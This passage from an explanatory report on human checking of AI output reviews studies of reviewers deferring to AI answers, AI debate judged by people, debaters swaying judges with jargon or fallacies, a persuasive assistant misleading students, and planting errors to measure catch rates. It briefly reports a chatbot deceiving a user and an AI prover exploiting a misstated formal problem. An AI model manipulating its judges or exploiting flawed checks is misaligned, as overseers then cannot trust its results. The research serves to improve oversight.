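The robot tasks show how such a loss could affect safety. Unaided, people correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions and to 81.2% with Sonnet's list, which nearly doubled the share of unsafe plans they let through. Accuracy on safe plans rose, which suggests that help made people more willing to approve both kinds of plan. On the simpler robot tasks, where the instructions spelled out the objects and actions, unaided people were a useful check on Sonnet. They refused 48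 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted.

Without help, people recognised deceptive statements about as well as if they had tossed a coin, getting 47% right on the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing. Over the whole dataset, Sonnet's list lowered their accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

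In one of these conversations, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot chose an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided people correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that answer, but also the view that the chatbot had truthfully stated what it didn't know, and two of the three people who saw the list chose the second answer.

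Gemini's smaller questions often left people little to do, although they were meant to draw on human judgement. On the questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. When people had to say which of two replies a user preferred, one of the smaller questions was which reply was better overall. That is almost the original question, and Gemini had already filled in its own choice.

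Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the unaided and assisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. But a weaker group should have done worse on all questions. People with help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which looks much more like reliance on the model. However, "wrong" here describes an answer the model gave separately, which could differ from the advice a person saw.

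A perfect method of choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided people would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried many methods, mostly based on how confident each side was. On average, even the best ones did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Letting the AI decide when it is confident worked for Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, but it evidently doesn't work for every task.

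### Deferring when unsure

In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. These people outperformed both the model alone and people without it, which seemed to show that people and an AI can do better together than either does alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the transcripts and found little sign that people successfully cross-examined the model on general-knowledge questions. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and people who answered incorrectly 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

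This simple strategy can beat both the person and the AI. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the AI is right on a share *a* of all questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, then the combined accuracy is:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*

Someone who knows 40% of the answers and otherwise accepts those of an AI that is right 70% of the time will score 82%. The improvement over the AI alone is *k* × (1 − *a*), or 12 percentage points here. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the improvement shrinks to 2 points. More importantly, this person never catches an error about anything they don't already know, and those are the errors scalable oversight is supposed to help catch.

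The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In Bowman and colleagues' other task, participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, so they could rarely know the answer themselves. Conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy in that task.

### Research after seeing the AI's answer

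Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could catch errors through their own research. Over several weeks, the 106 British freelancers they hired each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated which answer was right, saw an answer from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), revised their estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

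The group with the list got 73% of the questions right and the group without it 74%, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted them all would have done about as well without any research.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. They became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so the research had some value. But many took finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. That inference is reasonable only if the search would probably have turned up a contradiction had the answer been wrong, which is doubtful when someone spends 20 minutes researching an unfamiliar point of evidence law.

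GPT-4's research questions may not have been good enough to help. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the research questions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. On average, the experts thought only 39% of these research questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had labelled as high priority.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before searching. To find out how much harm seeing it first did, the researchers would have needed a group that searched before seeing the answer.

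The result is compatible with the benefit that Jain and colleagues found from quotations. Their raters checked sentences against quotations the AI had already picked out, and the display that helped them left out the AI's verdict. Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, had reworded many of their questions so that people couldn't find the answers by typing the questions into a search engine. Looking things up should work best when a source can plainly contradict the claim, so it should help much more with a date in a biography than with the likely outcome of a legal dispute.

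### Arguments for both answers

If people mostly find support for the answer they have seen, it might help to show them the case for the other answer too. *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes in detail an earlier experiment that tested this. In it, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

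Reading arguments for both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the arguments produced no reliable gain overall. People who read both sides got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, while the model alone got 75%. People who had read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers. So the arguments may have led people to catch more errors but also to doubt more answers that were right.

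The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's answer to one of them was wrong, which makes 192 wrong answers across both groups. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, an estimated catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat, so the person didn't need to correct it. In another 40, people succeeded through cross-examination, either by getting the model to contradict itself or by working out the answer from questioning it in different ways. But on the questions the model had answered correctly, people got only about 82% right, which means they rejected nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

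### Debate between two AIs

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and criticise each other's claims, and a person judges who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Rewarding the winner in training would give each model an incentive to find flaws in its opponent's case.

AI debate depends on a false claim being easier to refute than to defend. If one model gives medicine as the field of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, the other can quote the official citation, which is for chemistry. The first model must account for the quotation, and anything else it invents gives its opponent something new to refute. The judge needs no prior knowledge of Curie, but must recognise which side has failed to answer an objection. If judges can do this reliably, the best way for a model to win is to argue for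 the truth.

In early experiments, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debates than with a "consultancy", in which a single expert or AI argues for one answer. But debate did not help in every test. Jain and colleagues, who reviewed this research, conclude that it helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

The comparison with consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed it would have scored only 50%. In practice, a model usually gives the answer it considers best, so a judge who believes a good model will be right far more often. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which such a method beat this tougher comparison.

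In Jain and colleagues' own test of debate, raters saw two versions of the fact-checker's output, one for each verdict, but the two sides never replied to each other. Raters were less accurate with this than with search results and quotations. It didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when the AI was wrong, so they may have ignored the debate.

### Swaying the judge of a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win over human judges by style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to describe the case, make its accusation and reply to its opponent. The debaters had to stick to facts from the story, which the judges had not read.

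The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made the text longer, filled it with jargon, added logical fallacies, or tried to anchor the judge on information from earlier in the debate. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 judges read one debate, either original or rewritten, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

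Rewriting moved judges towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which technique works best, or that any particular one works.

Few judges noticed the manipulation. Asked after their verdict, about 30% correctly identified the side that the researchers had rewritten, and about 11% identified the technique. Of those who identified the side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but people may also be readier to call an argument biased if they have just rejected it.

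The design probably made manipulation easier than it would be in a real debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or translate the jargon, as opponents in a debate are meant to. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. On the other hand, they told the debaters which technique to use, and a model that learned from thousands of verdicts might find more effective ones.

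Perhaps more worryingly, arguing for the truth gave no visible advantage in these debates. Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they were right only about half of the time overall. Liu and colleagues made the cases hard by choosing as the rival the innocent person whom readers of the story most suspected. They interpret the gap as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap could also mean that two of the four stories were easier than the others.

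Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helps more than an AI's conclusions do. But the judges chose what to focus on, and they may have chosen physical evidence mainly when it pointed clearly to the culprit.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

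*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that whether people learn how far to trust an assistant they use repeatedly depends on whether they find out the right answers. American students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers made the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

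In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 95% of the students it had always told the truth, 80% of those it had misled half of the time, and 61% of those it had always misled. Students in the second experiment got no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Four wrong answers in a row did not make these students more cautious, although an introduction had told them that the model might not always be correct.

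The third experiment had 420 students. For each student, the researchers chose a last question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the model argue for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint that named this answer without reasons. The table shows how many of them switched to it.

| The assistant's record in the first four rounds | With feedback | Without feedback |
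|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint only, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint only, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust a bad assistant when they got feedback. Without it, an assistant that had always been wrong did at least as well as one that had always been right (48% against 38%, a difference that is not statistically reliable). But feedback also had a downside. When students had seen the assistant proved right four times, 67% of the time they gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. A checker who works with a generally accurate model is in much the same position when the model makes a mistake.

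Students' knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. The first conversation was always about a question the student felt sure about. In the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with the student in that conversation, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it argued for the truth and 57% of the time if it argued for a falsehood. On questions students were unsure about, true and false arguments worked about equally well.

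Students could also sense a problem without acting on it. In the experiment without feedback, they rated the truthful assistant as wrong less often than the other two, but they were equally likely to follow each of the three. Even with feedback, they couldn't tell whether a bad assistant was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The participants were psychology students who couldn't look anything up, and the model, which OpenAI has since retired, had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary assistant that makes unintentional mistakes may be less convincing. But in the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%).

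### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A checker who isn't sure can say so and pass the claim to somebody else. AI advice seems to make people much less likely to admit they don't know. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

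The report is based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, the source of the earlier questions about visual details in films. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", whether they asked for the advice or it was simply on the screen. If the accuracy figures count all questions, including those that people declined to answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

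The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show what happens when people use AI for ordinary questions. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to checking, because many people who would have admitted that they couldn't judge a question instead accepted an answer they couldn't verify, and felt surer of it.

Financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped a little. They raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%, according to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. People also asked for the AI's advice less often and followed it less, but they were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI to ask.

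## Running a review and measuring what it misses

The records of an ordinary review show only the errors that reviewers caught, so an organisation can't use them to tell how well its people check AI output. To estimate how many errors they missed, it can plant errors of its own and count how many the reviewers find. It can also have two people review the same text and compare their findings. Both methods can make a review look better than it is.

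### The order of work

Suppose a hospital wants to check a long AI-written guide to blood thinners before its doctors use it. It could follow the steps below in order. Research supports some steps better than others, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. List the claims. Somebody splits the guide into separate statements, including the ones that questions and subordinate clauses take for granted. A specialist also writes down, before reading the guide, what it ought to contain. Otherwise the list will have no entry for a missing warning.
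2. Give software whatever it can settle. It can redo the arithmetic, run any code, confirm that a cited paper exists and search the paper for a quotation.
3. Assign the remaining claims by expertise. A pharmacist takes the doses, for example, and a surgeon takes the advice on stopping the drug before an operation.
4. Plant errors of each class in the reviewers' copy, and keep a list of them so that none reaches the final version.
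5. Record each verdict, the reason for any rejection, and the reviewer's confidence.
6. Report the catch rate for each class of error, together with the false alarm rate.

The reason for a rejection matters because a reviewer who sends back a table over a misspelt drug name hasn't caught the wrong dose beside it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the errors, so researchers can score whether a judge found the actual flaw as well as whether the judge rejected the solution. The collection's main use so far has been to test AI models, but a hospital could score its reviewers in the same way.

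### What tests and proof checkers leave to people

An automated test gives the same result however convincing the code looks. But someone still has to decide whether the test checks the right condition, and a test can check a similar condition instead, just as a sentence can make a claim that is close to the correct one.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a program that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. To test the program, an AI writes an assertion, a line of code that raises an alarm if a stated condition is false. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers in different positions. If the list is 2, 2, 9, it ignores the pair of 2s and raises an alarm about a correct program. It also checks nothing when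 the program answers "no", so a program that always answers "no" would pass.

In one experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions, about half of them incorrect. They caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. Plain English explanations didn't help overall, and inaccurate ones made people more confident than no explanation. The assertions came from old OpenAI models. Current models would probably write fewer incorrect ones, but that doesn't make the incorrect ones easier to recognise.

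People also run tests that couldn't reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Some of the agent's programs contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't expose, and participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functions. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

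People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They did some extra checking in 65 cases, but tested something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. A log that records only whether a reviewer ran extra checks would therefore make this review look much more effective than it was.

Machine checking is strongest in mathematics. Checking an ordinary written proof is extremely labour-intensive, as the research group Epoch AI notes, but software can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

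*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed a fault in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these figures aren't error rates.

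Some of the faults come from Lean's own conventions. With the natural numbers, for instance, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, which can silently change what a formula means. Others look like the errors that readers miss in prose. One problem swapped two symbols in the solution of an equation, giving x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ instead of u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists omitted parts, helpful extra assumptions and the wrong type of number among the common faults in another collection. A statement about all real numbers might become one about non-negative numbers only, which can be much easier to prove.

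*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the public collection of that name, reports 291 corrected misstatements, fewer than the 511 merged fixes in the outside count mentioned earlier, perhaps because one misstatement can take several fixes. One misstatement was in a definition meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. As written, it also covered the coefficients beyond the polynomial's last term, which are all zero and therefore even. No polynomial could satisfy it, so any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been trivially true. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven had minor changes of meaning, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. An AI could have received credit for proving too little only on those last three.

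A well-documented case is Erdős Problem 124, about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a proof that Lean accepted. Nguyễn (2025) told a forum of Lean users about it in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right.

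Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, then explained on the forum that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result, and that nobody noticed until the AI solved it.

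Lean correctly verified the proof. The weak point was the wording of the problem, which closely resembled the harder question. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Translating a problem into Lean can also introduce mistakes. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

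Mathematicians now take several precautions that would suit other fields. *Formal Conjectures* has people review each statement before anybody has proved it, so a prover can't substitute an easier one unnoticed. It also tests definitions on simple cases with known answers, has AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements, and has people inspect any result on an open problem. For its own set of Erdős problems, Epoch AI had Bloom review every statement that software had translated. A company could similarly write its tests from the requirements before anybody sees the AI's code, then check that they reject an obviously wrong program, such as one that always answers "no".

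### Planting errors

Planting errors lets the hospital estimate its catch rate directly. If it plants 60, ten from each of the six classes described earlier, and its reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 67%. A different set of 60 would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a share, gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 77%. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many planted errors. Even if the reviewers caught all 60, the interval would still extend down to 94%.

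The figures for each class of error are much less certain. If reviewers catch nine of the ten repeated errors, the interval runs from 60% to 98%. If they catch four of the ten wrong numbers and negations, it runs from 17% to 69%. The difference is worth investigating but could still be luck, so the hospital should pool results from several reviews before it reorganises anything. The intervals also assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely, so they are too narrow if, for example, one tired reviewer handled a third of the errors.

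The hospital can use the catch rate to estimate how many genuine errors remain. If the reviewers also found 12 genuine errors and caught two thirds of all errors, the guide had about 18 to begin with and still has about six. Using the ends of the interval instead of 67% gives a range of about four to ten remaining errors.

This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the genuine ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the share of defects people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a difference that hadn't shown up in the pilot study. A hospital that happened to plant errors like the easily caught ones would greatly underestimate what its reviewers miss. Genuine errors from the same AI system, especially ones that earlier reviewers missed, are probably the best models for planted errors. If the worry is deliberate deception, the hospital should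 also have somebody write errors designed to get past its reviewers.

Planted errors need checking too. Experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical items in *FindTheFlaws* unambiguous and ready to use. If a planted "error" is arguably true, a reviewer who accepts it will wrongly count as having missed an error.

### Comparing two reviewers

A hospital that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people review the guide separately and look at how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in the next catch have marks.

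Suppose the guide contains 100 errors. Half are easy, and each reviewer catches 80% of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer catches 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, or 50 in total. Their findings overlap on 32 easy errors and two hard ones, or 34 in total.

The hospital knows only that each reviewer found 50 errors and that both found 34 of the same ones. The second reviewer found 34 of the first reviewer's 50, or 68%, which looks like the share of all errors that the second reviewer catches. If it is, the second reviewer's 50 errors are 68% of the total, so the total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74.

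| | Estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the guide | 74 | 100 |
| Found by at least one reviewer | 66 | 66 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 34 |

The estimate is far too low because the errors the first reviewer found were mostly easy to catch. The second reviewer caught 68% of those but only 50% of all the errors. The reviewers never spoke to or influenced each other, but they found the same errors hard to catch.

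The more the reviewers' blind spots overlap, the better the review looks. If both reviewers caught every easy error and no hard ones, they would find the same 50, and the formula would give zero as the number missed. Two doctors who trained together might come close to this on some subjects, and so might two copies of the same AI model.

Estimating each class separately removes the bias in this example. For the easy errors, 40 × 40 / 32 gives 50, and for the hard ones, 10 × 10 / 2 also gives 50. But the hospital would have to know which errors belong to which class, and the second estimate depends on just two errors that both reviewers found. If they had one hard error in common, the formula would give 100, and if they had three, it would give 33.

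When reviewers have different strengths, the formula overestimates the number of errors instead. Suppose there are 50 medical errors and 50 legal ones, and one reviewer catches 80% of the medical errors and 20% of the legal ones, while the other does the reverse. Each again finds 50 errors, but they share only 16, so the formula gives a total of 156 instead of 100. This pair is still better than the earlier one, because together they find 84 errors instead of 66. A hospital should therefore choose reviewers who know different things and use planted errors to measure how well they do.

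People also mistakenly assume independence when they combine their own opinion with an AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists in an experiment treated AI predictions and their own information as statistically independent. If a shadow on a scan misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Bottoms and colleagues found this with questions like the one about Moses, and the effect is well established in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

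In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a change in criterion. People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, although they are no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep a better criterion when targets became rare again. The same approach might help reviewers of AI output, who may read hundreds of correct claims between errors, although searching a picture for tools is quite different from reading a medical guide.

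Planting errors should therefore improve a review as well as measure it, particularly if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had turned out. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks revealed the defect. Part of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks.

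The benefit may fade quickly. The experiment also included programs with an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. When a hidden defect came directly after one of these, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct program in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

If planted errors make reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in a review without them. Suppose the hospital's guide has 400 claims, of which 18 are wrong. Falsifying another 60 raises the share of false claims from about one in 22 to one in five. A catch rate of 67% under those conditions is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers would catch in the next guide if nobody planted any. The hospital would do better to plant three errors in each of 20 documents and keep doing so.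 It would still have 60 errors to count, and reviewers would always work under the conditions in which it measured them. It should also track the false alarm rate, since reviewers who expect more errors will probably reject more true claims.

### Errors that reviewers attribute to an AI

Reviewers may treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The grade was always wrong, since some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or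 an AI. The teachers then gave the grade they thought was fair.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, those who saw the AI label ended up 0.30 points further from the fair grade (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Goulas and colleagues describe this as a 22% larger gap, though the unadjusted averages in the table differ by only 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to +0.41, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

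These teachers had the list of right answers in front of them, so they hardly needed to look for the error. Many still stayed close to the 5, whoever had given it. The problem was fairly large even without the AI label, and the label made it somewhat worse.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent, so teachers defer to it. Their evidence is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, and they gave these ratings after deciding on a grade. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

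The hospital should therefore plant errors that forbid a safe drug combination as well as errors that allow a dangerous one, because reviewers who reliably correct one kind may let the other stand. It could also hide which passages an AI wrote, but then reviewers couldn't look out for the mistakes AI systems typically make.

### Time and effort

Thorough checking is slow. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the missed defects. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the defects than beginners (57% against 17%), but the groups had only seven and six people.

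Kaufman and Murali's programmers needed 45 to 60 minutes for a session with ten assertions. The researchers chose ten because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. At about five minutes per claim, the hospital's 400 claims would take 33 hours. Most claims in a medical guide are easier to judge than a line of code, but the time required and the loss of attention are still good reasons to let software check what it can and to give people short batches.

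*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must constantly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. It recommends that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their own skills. It is a position paper and does not test these measures.

In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people also put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This is efficient if the AI's confidence is justified, but it means the AI's confident errors get the least scrutiny. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should therefore hide the AI's confidence until the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

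Reviewers also have trouble knowing when to stop. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who points out that people generally know when something they are writing is finished, but a person checking it doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. The article's headline makes the much bigger claim that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains, which would need measurements of both the time AI saves and the time checking takes.

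Planted errors can help the hospital decide when to stop reviewing. In the earlier example, reviewers caught two thirds of the planted errors, and about six genuine ones remained. If each further review also caught two thirds of the remaining errors, the second would find about four and the third one or two. The hospital might pay for a third review of the doses but stop after the first for the chapter on the drug's history. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the later reviews will find fewer than this, and the hospital should spend the money on a reviewer with different expertise.
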